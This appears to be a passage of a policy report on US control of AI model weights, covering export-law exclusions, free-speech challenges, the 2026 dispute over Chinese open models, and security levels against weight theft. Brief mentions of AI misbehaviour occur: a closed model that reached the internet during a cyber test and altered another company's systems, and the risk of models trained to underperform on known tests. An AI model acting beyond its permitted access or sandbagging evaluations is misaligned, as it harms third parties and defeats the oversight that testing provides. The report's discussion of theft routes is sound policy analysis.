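The drawback is that companies cannot predict the result, and nobody can easily check that officials treat similar models alike. HSF Kramer warns that requirements imposed informally are more volatile and open to sudden reversal. It also doubts how voluntary a review can be when a company that declines may face export controls just before a launch.

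Publishing the criteria would help, but the government has been slow to do so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finalised the framework under the executive order in August without releasing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that had seen the rules were the large ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. This omission is awkward because open-source releases cannot be reversed.

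There is a fair reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. Officials could still publish which abilities they test for, who decides, how long the review takes and what follows from each result.

### Expiry dates and triggers

A rule can deal with some of the uncertainty by stating in advance when it will change. NTIA recommended in 2024 that for each risk the government keep a set of early indicators, a threshold for each one and a list of possible responses. Under that plan, crossing a threshold would only have prompted officials to consider acting. A stricter rule could attach the response to the threshold:

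- **Tightening:** when a closed model first shows a stated dangerous ability, developers may not transfer the weights of any model with that ability until it has passed a test without safeguards.
- **Loosening:** when an open model reaches the same level of that ability, the restriction ends for closed models at or below that level.
- **Expiry:** the restriction ends after a fixed period unless officials renew it and publish their reasons.

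A tightening trigger saves time when open models are close behind closed ones. If the gap is three months and testing takes 30 days, officials have about two months to agree on a restriction and bring it into force. Agreeing on the restriction in advance leaves more of that time to implement it. The trigger should depend on what closed models can do, because by the time an open model shows the dangerous ability, it is too late to keep that model out of circulation.

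Loosening triggers prevent a restriction from outliving its purpose, but they should compare the dangerous ability itself, not overall benchmark scores.

When a restriction has an expiry date, officials have to justify renewing it with current evidence. The EAR's 0Y521 category already works this way, with a one-year limit. For weights, though, a lapse can be irreversible, because a developer can publish them the day the restriction ends, and renewing it the next day would be too late. Officials should therefore have to decide on renewal some weeks before the expiry date.

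Officials also need to know what happens if a test is unfinished at the deadline. In the worked example, a developer that has waited one quarter without a result has seven useful quarters left. Waiting one more quarter for the result is then worth 4.44, compared with 2.625 for publishing untested. Waiting another quarter remains worthwhile until the model has about two useful quarters left. This supports an automatic extension for unfinished tests, but the extension should be limited because an agency that could extend the deadline indefinitely could keep a safe model closed by never finishing its work.

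## Weights that are published to everyone

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to every high-risk party at once. It cannot screen recipients, because anyone can download the files and pass them on. American export law does not restrict published material, and a ban on publication in the United States would raise a free-speech question that no court has settled for weights. Governments can impose controls elsewhere, such as on the websites that host the files and the businesses that use them, but these controls mostly affect people who obey the law.

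### The publication exclusion

Under section 734.7 of the EAR (15 C.F.R. 734.7), unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (BIS, *§ 734.7 Published*). It can be made available through a library or an open conference. *Publicly Available*, guidance from the American physics laboratory SLAC, adds posting on a public website. Whether weights count as technology or software does not matter here, because the exclusion covers both.

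The condition about further dissemination could matter for some releases. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets terms for users, but terms on how people use the weights do not obviously restrict them from sharing the weights. A developer that made people promise not to share the weights before downloading them would have a weaker claim to have published them.

The exclusion is much older than today's AI models. Before 1996, a general licence let anyone export technical data that was already public. The Commerce Department wrote the present exclusion into the EAR when it rewrote the regulations in 1996. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) extended it to technology that "will be published", so a scientist could send a paper to a foreign editor before it appeared. Stopping one person from sending abroad what anyone can read in a library achieves little, and requiring permission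 to publish looks a lot like censorship.

BIS has made exceptions, though. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists one, for certain encryption software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also lists a second, which BIS added in 2020. It covers files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. BIS could write a third exception for the weights of models with specified dangerous abilities. The exception for gun files would be the closest precedent, because weights are also files that a machine uses directly.

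### The gap in the 2025 control

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exclusion of published weights left the January 2025 control covering only a narrow class of models, with most open-source development outside it. BIS accepted this gap because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights were greater than the risks.

That judgement was reasonable in January 2025. The strongest models were closed, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to charge for it, so the exclusion was unlikely to lead the top developers to publish their weights. The case for it has weakened since, because the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed model in December 2026.

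Stopping only American developers from publishing weights would achieve little at present. By Raschka's estimates, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If BIS had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, a high-risk party could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better overall. An American ban would help only if an American company were about to publish a model that no foreign developer had matched, either overall or in a particular dangerous skill.

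A practical objection, from an article in Just Security, is that export controls would end open access because developers would have to check who their customers were. The article predicts that this would hold back American innovation and do little about foreign risks or misuse at home.

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. An opponent of licensing could use it to argue as follows:

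1. Model weights are a form of speech, as courts have found source code to be.
2. A rule against publishing weights without a licence is a prior restraint, which means that it stops speech before it happens.
3. The government may license speech in advance only with strict safeguards, such as short deadlines and prompt review by a court.
4. Export licensing lacks those safeguards.
5. The government therefore cannot use export licensing to stop a developer from publishing weights.

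The first step relies on lawsuits about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to share it. Officials refused to let him share either the source code or an academic paper describing the algorithm. According to the legal website Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

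Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a firmer ruling in 2000. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The decision still stands, but it binds federal courts in only four states.

People write and read source code, but nobody writes weights by hand, and a person would learn nothing from looking through a trillion of them. Researchers do study weights with special tools, however, and publishing the weights is the simplest way to let others check a finding. Another article in Lawfare goes further and argues that large language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment criticism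 of SB 1047, California's proposed safety law, "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

The argument is most convincing for a scientist who posts weights so that others can examine them, and least convincing for a company that supplies weights to run a customer's call centre. The same weights can serve both purposes, so a court could reasonably accept or reject the argument.

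### Function and irreversibility

Even if weights are speech, the government can argue that it is regulating what the file does, whatever ideas it may express. The court in *Junger v. Daley* said that courts should consider what code does and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

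Which models the rule covers affects whether it is constitutional. A licence requirement would be fairly easy to defend if it covered only models that tests had shown could help someone make a pathogen. It would be harder to defend if it covered every model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, because it would also stop people from publishing harmless models.

The litigation over 3D-printed guns shows how judges may treat a file that nobody can take back. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether the files needed an export licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. It later sued and asked the court for permission to post files while the case continued.

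In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the company post the pistol files while its case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. Files posted now would stay online for good even if the company later lost, while waiting would only delay their release if it won. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible decisions has the same structure, and a government could use it to seek a delay in the release of a dangerous model. But the court was reviewing a temporary decision, so the ruling does not establish that a permanent ban would be lawful. Copies of the files also stayed available on other websites throughout the case.

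The government settled with the company in 2018 and agreed to let it publish. Several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. BIS added the exception for gun files in 2020, when responsibility for many firearms exports moved from the State Department to Commerce.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

The third step of the argument comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period. If the censor wants to ban a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly.

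The 1999 opinion in Bernstein's case found that encryption licensing failed this test because an application could remain undecided indefinitely, the applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal, and officials had almost unlimited discretion. The fourth step is still convincing. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect at once, with no end date and no explanation. It concerned hosted models, but a similar letter forbidding a developer to publish weights would be easy to challenge.

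Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, had advised NTIA that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Including these protections is sensible because a government that assumes weights are not speech could have its whole licensing system struck down in court when it needs to stop a dangerous release.

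A scheme that followed *Freedman* might work like this:

- **Standard:** the law names the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, so officials cannot refuse a licence for other reasons.
- **Deadline:** officials have 30 days to test the model. The developer may publish on the 31st day unless the government has gone to court.
- **Proof:** the government has to show that the model is dangerous. The developer does not have to show that it is safe.
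- **Review:** a judge rules within another 30 days, and can examine secret evidence in private.

An agency that had not finished its test would have to persuade a judge to allow more time. The scheme would still hurt an honest developer. Sixty days is almost as long as Moonshot took to catch up with Fable 5.1, so a developer could win in court after rivals had already overtaken its model.

These protections would mainly benefit American developers, since a company has no First Amendment rights when it publishes from Beijing. But the Supreme Court held in 1965, in a case about communist literature sent by mail, that Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. An American who reposted Chinese weights could also claim that doing so is protected speech. A ban on Chinese models would therefore still raise First Amendment issues.

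### What a government can still control

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, such as advanced chips. Other laws can apply at several points between the developer and the user.

| Point of control | What a government can do | Main weakness |
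|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Require tests, delay the release or forbid it | Cannot compel a developer abroad |
| Website hosting the files | Order it to remove them | Foreign sites and private copies remain |
| Cloud company offering the model | Order it to stop | A customer can load a copy onto rented chips |
| Business using the model | Ban the use or require disclosure | Attackers ignore the ban |

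Only a rule for developers can completely keep weights from a high-risk party, because it applies before anyone downloads them. The other three measures make a public model harder to find or use.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a ban on published weights could be enforced. A would-be attacker has to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. MacCarthy compares open weights to guns and child abuse images, which governments ban even though some people still obtain them. Many people consider a ban on published weights unenforceable. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

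Both arguments are partly right, because attackers differ in skill and resources. A foreign intelligence service can copy the file on the day of release and run it on its own chips, so removing the file from Hugging Face a month later would not affect it. An amateur who cannot set up a server may give up if no well-known company offers the model. MacCarthy's comparison with guns works better for the amateur, although each gun has to reach its buyer physically, while one foreign website can supply the weights to everyone.

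Cloud companies can easily stop selling access to a named model. They would find it harder to stop a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights privately, because they would have to inspect what customers run. MacCarthy recognises that the main difficulty is with services and companies outside American jurisdiction.

A 2024 law set a precedent for restricting hosting by barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok while its Chinese parent controlled it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the government's concern about the data that TikTok collected on Americans. That concern does not apply to weights that run on a user's own machine and send nothing to China. To defend an order against Hugging Face, the government would need a different reason, such as evidence that the model gives attackers serious help.

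### Barring businesses from using a model

A ban on business use is the easiest of these controls to enforce, because large companies have lawyers and auditors and could lose government contracts. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a post on the company's website that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

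Recent breaches in South Korea support Amodei's point. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says they hit several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A rule against American companies using DeepSeek's models would not have affected that attacker.

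Besides misuse by attackers, the committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, and that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A ban on business use could reduce the risks of dependence and undetected behaviour even if every attacker kept a copy.

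The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A company that has downloaded weights can keep using them if relations with China break down, and can switch to another model more easily than a rural phone company can replace its towers. But Chinese developers have some influence over future terms. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

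Enforcement depends on knowing which models a company uses. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that much of the economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track. A supplier can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing the model's origin, so the buyer may break a ban without knowing it.

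### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's unveiling of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 started a public argument about all these measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's shock that a Chinese open-weight model had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's models, and the administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

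Commerce had already considered using the Entity List. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) claims that listing Chinese laboratories would have effectively barred American companies from using those laboratories' models without a licence.

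The Entity List restricts exports to listed parties, and an American who downloads a free file from a Chinese developer is not exporting anything. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is on the list and still publishes its weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy American chips, which may slow its next model, but it does not withdraw the models the company has already published.

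Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in a campaign led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The letter had 77 signatories at first (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*) and later more than 200, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and DoorDash.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse a modified copy. But they oppose a ban, mainly because open weights let small companies and universities use advanced models cheaply, give customers control over their own data, and let many more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers also use the technique legitimately. They never mention China, although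 the proposals they were answering were about Chinese models.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that did not sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his post of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

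Amodei's main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The signatories' argument is more plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it within hours. Software defenders could instead use a closed model through hosted access, but the developers of the strongest cyber models have at times offered them only to selected partners. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may therefore have no comparable model except an open one.

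David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Axios reports that he warned of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench large companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American laboratories from competition, but denied that this was ever his aim. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent those chips out. Having a commercial interest doesn't make either side's arguments wrong. It is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's position, since the company opposed the ban that would have helped it.

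### Proposals to test open models

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also argues for mandatory testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

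The administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, which MacCarthy considers a mistake. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the tests that apply to the closed model. Option value is a reason to think the open version needs those tests more.

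Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it. If the model is still not dangerous, it matters much less what later users remove. This addresses the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards.

Foreign developers are a bigger problem for this proposal. No American agency can make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it, and testing a model after release cannot keep the weights from anyone. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. Chinese developers that earn money from American customers through hosted services or commercial licences would then have a reason to cooperate. A developer that publishes mainly for prestige, or because its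 government wants it to, would lose less by refusing.

### What Washington had decided by December 2026

The talk of sanctions did not lead to a general ban. Zhou reported on 15 October that the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks later.

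The main new restriction that autumn was BIS's November rule on chips. The Select Committee on the CCP, in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), welcomed it as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule may slow the training of future open models, but it does not restrict publishing, downloading or using weights.

In Congress, most proposals concerned government purchases and competition. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Zhou describes two stricter proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October:

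- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar the federal government from buying or using AI models from certain foreign developers, as well as software built on them. It has limited exceptions, including one for security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and models substantially derived from theirs.

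The House committees published their report on 20 November. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the AI components in a product), and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

Such a list would help with "derived", the hardest term to apply in the Senate proposal. The proposal covers models made from a restricted one by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. A contractor can declare that it fine-tuned Kimi K3, but it may not know whether a supplier trained a small model partly on Kimi K3's answers. Unless the supplier kept records, the contractor would have no reliable way to find out.

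## Keeping restricted weights from being stolen or leaked

Licensing rules govern what law-abiding holders do with a model's weights, but they do not make the weights hard to steal. If the United States blocks the transfer of a model to a foreign intelligence agency, the agency can try to break into the developer's servers, bribe an engineer, or attack a British laboratory that lawfully received the same file. A recipient that passed every check can also leak the weights through carelessness. The restriction stops a determined party only if every holder can withstand that party's attempts to steal the weights.

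Refusing to transfer weights can be useful even if their security is imperfect, because theft takes skill, time and money. A small group that wants help with a biological weapon may lack all three. How useful a refusal is depends on which attackers the holders can stop.

### Leaks through approved recipients

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, found that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked irreversibly.

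The first case was LLaMA, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Although Meta had chosen the first recipients, it could no longer control who else got a copy. The leak probably had little lasting effect, because in July Meta made a stronger successor, Llama 2, available to almost anyone.

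The second case involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models.

The Meta and Mistral leaks both began with access the developer had granted. Checks on nationality, ownership and purpose would probably have cleared most of the people involved. The companies could have prevented these leaks by offering hosted access instead, because the researchers and the customer would never have had the weights.

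### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. They include exploiting outdated software, stealing passwords, compromising a supplier, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes to study the theft of AI research methods.

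| Level | Attack it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Restricted ways of using the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
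| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few outside suppliers |

Insiders belong at the same security level as criminal gangs, SL3, because a senior researcher needs little money to steal a file they can already open. SL2 systems are not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

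Much of the defence consists of limiting how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can access them and in what ways. Most employees need to run the model but not to read its weights, so a developer can give them a program that returns answers without releasing the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less when people use the model through such a program, because they cannot easily copy the weights.

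Limiting how fast data can leave a server makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. A one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but about 93 days if the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second. That limit still allows the server to send about 30,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to normal use. Scale may partly explain the disagreement, since a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different piece of the file from each and have all of it in under a day.

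RAND also recommends independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 would get through four. But if a single administrator's account opens all four, a thief who takes over that account can get through them all.

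In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but building data centres that meet it is much harder than writing it. The levels are a useful common scale, but the experts disagreed about what would stop the strongest states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

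### Where developers stand

Developers publish more about their intentions than about their defences, partly because the details would help attackers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it required two people to authorise access to its weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Those measures resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but a company can adopt some of them without reaching either level.

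Two outside estimates, neither based on an inspection, put the leading companies at around SL3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes their security as broadly equivalent to that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no company had said so publicly.

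If these estimates are right, leading developers can probably stop most criminal groups but not a capable state that makes a serious effort. This is a significant weakness in an export control because hostile states and their intelligence agencies are among its main targets. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

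AI companies did not promise to close this gap soon. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of their plans, found that only Anthropic aimed to protect its weights against states. Anthropic's policy at the time planned that protection for when AI would dramatically speed up AI progress, and the reviewer doubted that the company would be ready by then. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most.

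Research methods are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a short conversation. A state with plenty of chips could use stolen methods to train its own model without taking the weights. A group without those chips would gain much less, so protecting the weights matters most against parties that cannot train a frontier model themselves.

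### Breaches and confirmed thefts

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two breaches at leading American developers. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the model's limited release began.

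Neither incident is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. But the April breach shows how intruders can gain access through an approved party, even when the list of recipients is short. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, and the intruders still got in through a contractor.

The lack of a publicly confirmed theft would be only weak evidence that nobody had stolen weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. An intelligence agency that stole them would also have good reason to keep quiet, since publishing them would give up its advantage and alert the developer.

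What a thief does with stolen weights determines how far the restriction still works. If someone posts the weights online, any high-risk party can get them. If a state steals them and keeps them secret, the restriction has failed against that state but may still keep them from a terrorist group.

### Storage abroad

In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached security conditions to weights that left the United States. A company headquartered in a partner country could receive controlled weights without a licence only if the exporter ensured that the recipient had taken specified security measures. BIS set a deadline of January 2026 for those measures, eight months later than for the rest of the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, so no company had to take the measures.

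The rule's provisions on advanced chips went further in specifying which companies to check. BIS recognised that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips and manage its digital security. For a data centre to get approved status, the owner of the chips had to apply. If a different company operated the chips, it needed approval too. The owner also had to name any other company whose part in the operation it could not vouch for, and BIS could require written assurances from that company.

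Checks on a company receiving model weights should also cover the people who can get to them where they are stored. Suppose a German car maker lawfully receives a model and runs it on rented servers in Spain. The cloud company's administrators may be able to access the file, and a security firm decides who enters the building. An official who checked only the car maker would miss the people best placed to copy the weights. A licence should therefore name the site and its operator as well as the customer, and require a new check if the customer moves the file.

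The security of model weights depends on the country where they are stored as well as the company storing them. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. Such a service might enter the building or tap its connections, and a well-run company can do little to stop it. Under the 2025 exception, a British company could have kept controlled weights in most countries, but its good record in London would have been limited evidence that its servers were safe in a country with an aggressive security service.

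### The risk of many copies

Each additional holder adds a chance of loss. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 100 organisations hold a model's weights, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the file in a given year:

- chance that one holder keeps it safe: 0.99
- chance that all 100 keep it safe: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
- chance of at least one loss: 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

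In this example, a leak from at least one of the 100 holders is more likely than not, even though each has a good record. With only ten holders, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Making each of the 100 holders ten times safer would reduce the risk by about as much, but inspecting ten sites is easier than greatly improving 100.

The risk also depends on how long the weights must stay secret. If they must stay secret only until open models catch up overall, which takes about three months, the chance that at least one of the 100 holders loses them in that time is about 22 per cent. They need protection for longer if the model has a dangerous capability in which open models are further behind.

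Real failures are not independent, because many holders may use the same cloud company or software, and one flaw can expose them all. RAND cites the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, as an example of what a flaw in widely used software can do. The last column of this table adds a 5 per cent yearly chance that a shared flaw exposes every copy.

| Holders | Chance of a loss in three months | Chance of a loss in a year | In a year, with the shared flaw |
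|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 22% | 63% | 65% |

Reducing the number of holders from 100 to ten still lowers the yearly risk a great deal, but reducing it further cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. Past that point, it is better to fix the shared weakness or add a security layer that does not depend on the same software.

Correlation can also make the simple calculation overstate the risk. If each holder's 1 per cent risk came entirely from one shared flaw, either all of them would lose the file in the same year or none would, so the chance of any loss would be 1 per cent. Losing 100 copies at once would be little worse than losing one, because a thief needs only one copy.

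Attackers also look for the weakest holder. Suppose that 99 holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the weights and one careless holder has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one loss is about 28 per cent. Making the 99 perfectly secure would reduce it only to 20 per cent, while cutting the careless holder's risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce it to under 10 per cent. Inspectors should find and fix the worst site first, or take the weights away from it.

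Hosted access can reduce the number of organisations that hold the weights while letting the others keep using the model. If the 100 organisations used the model from three secure sites instead of each holding a copy, the chance of a loss in a year would fall from 63 per cent to about 3 per cent, not counting shared flaws. OpenAI described a similar approach in October 2023, when it was sharing the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft and giving other parties access through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

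Each of the three sites would be a more attractive target than any one of the 100, so each would need stronger protection. Customers could still distil the model, and organisations that must work without an outside connection, such as some military users, would still need their own copies. Regulators could limit the number of these exceptions and inspect each one.

### What makes security rules work

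A developer that loses its weights bears only part of the harm, so it may spend less on security than the public would want. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry bodies had set them up because they believed that the market alone would not produce enough protection. The study found that four things were critical:

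- **Capacity:** an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- **Requirements:** clear expectations for protecting systems, data and sites.
- **Verification:** audits, reports or other checks on whether companies comply.
- **Enforcement:** penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as an authorisation.

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The licence exception for weights looks weakest on verification. It made the exporter responsible for ensuring that the recipient was secure, but an exporter that wants the business has a reason to accept the recipient's written assurances. An inspector with no stake in the deal would be more reliable.

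Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the industry in designing them. A data centre that holds a frontier model's weights might need protection against states, while a small company with an older model might need only basic security. If regulators required SL4 from both, the small company would pay heavily to protect weights that few people would try to steal.

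The study compares four ways of applying these lessons to AI:

| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Medium to low | Low |
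| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, a government institute would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and have the power to suspend their operations. Of the four approaches, only this one covers every high-risk developer, and it has the best chance of producing defences against states. Voluntary cooperation could still help with particular weaknesses, for example by giving developers intelligence about attacks and access to government vetting for their staff.

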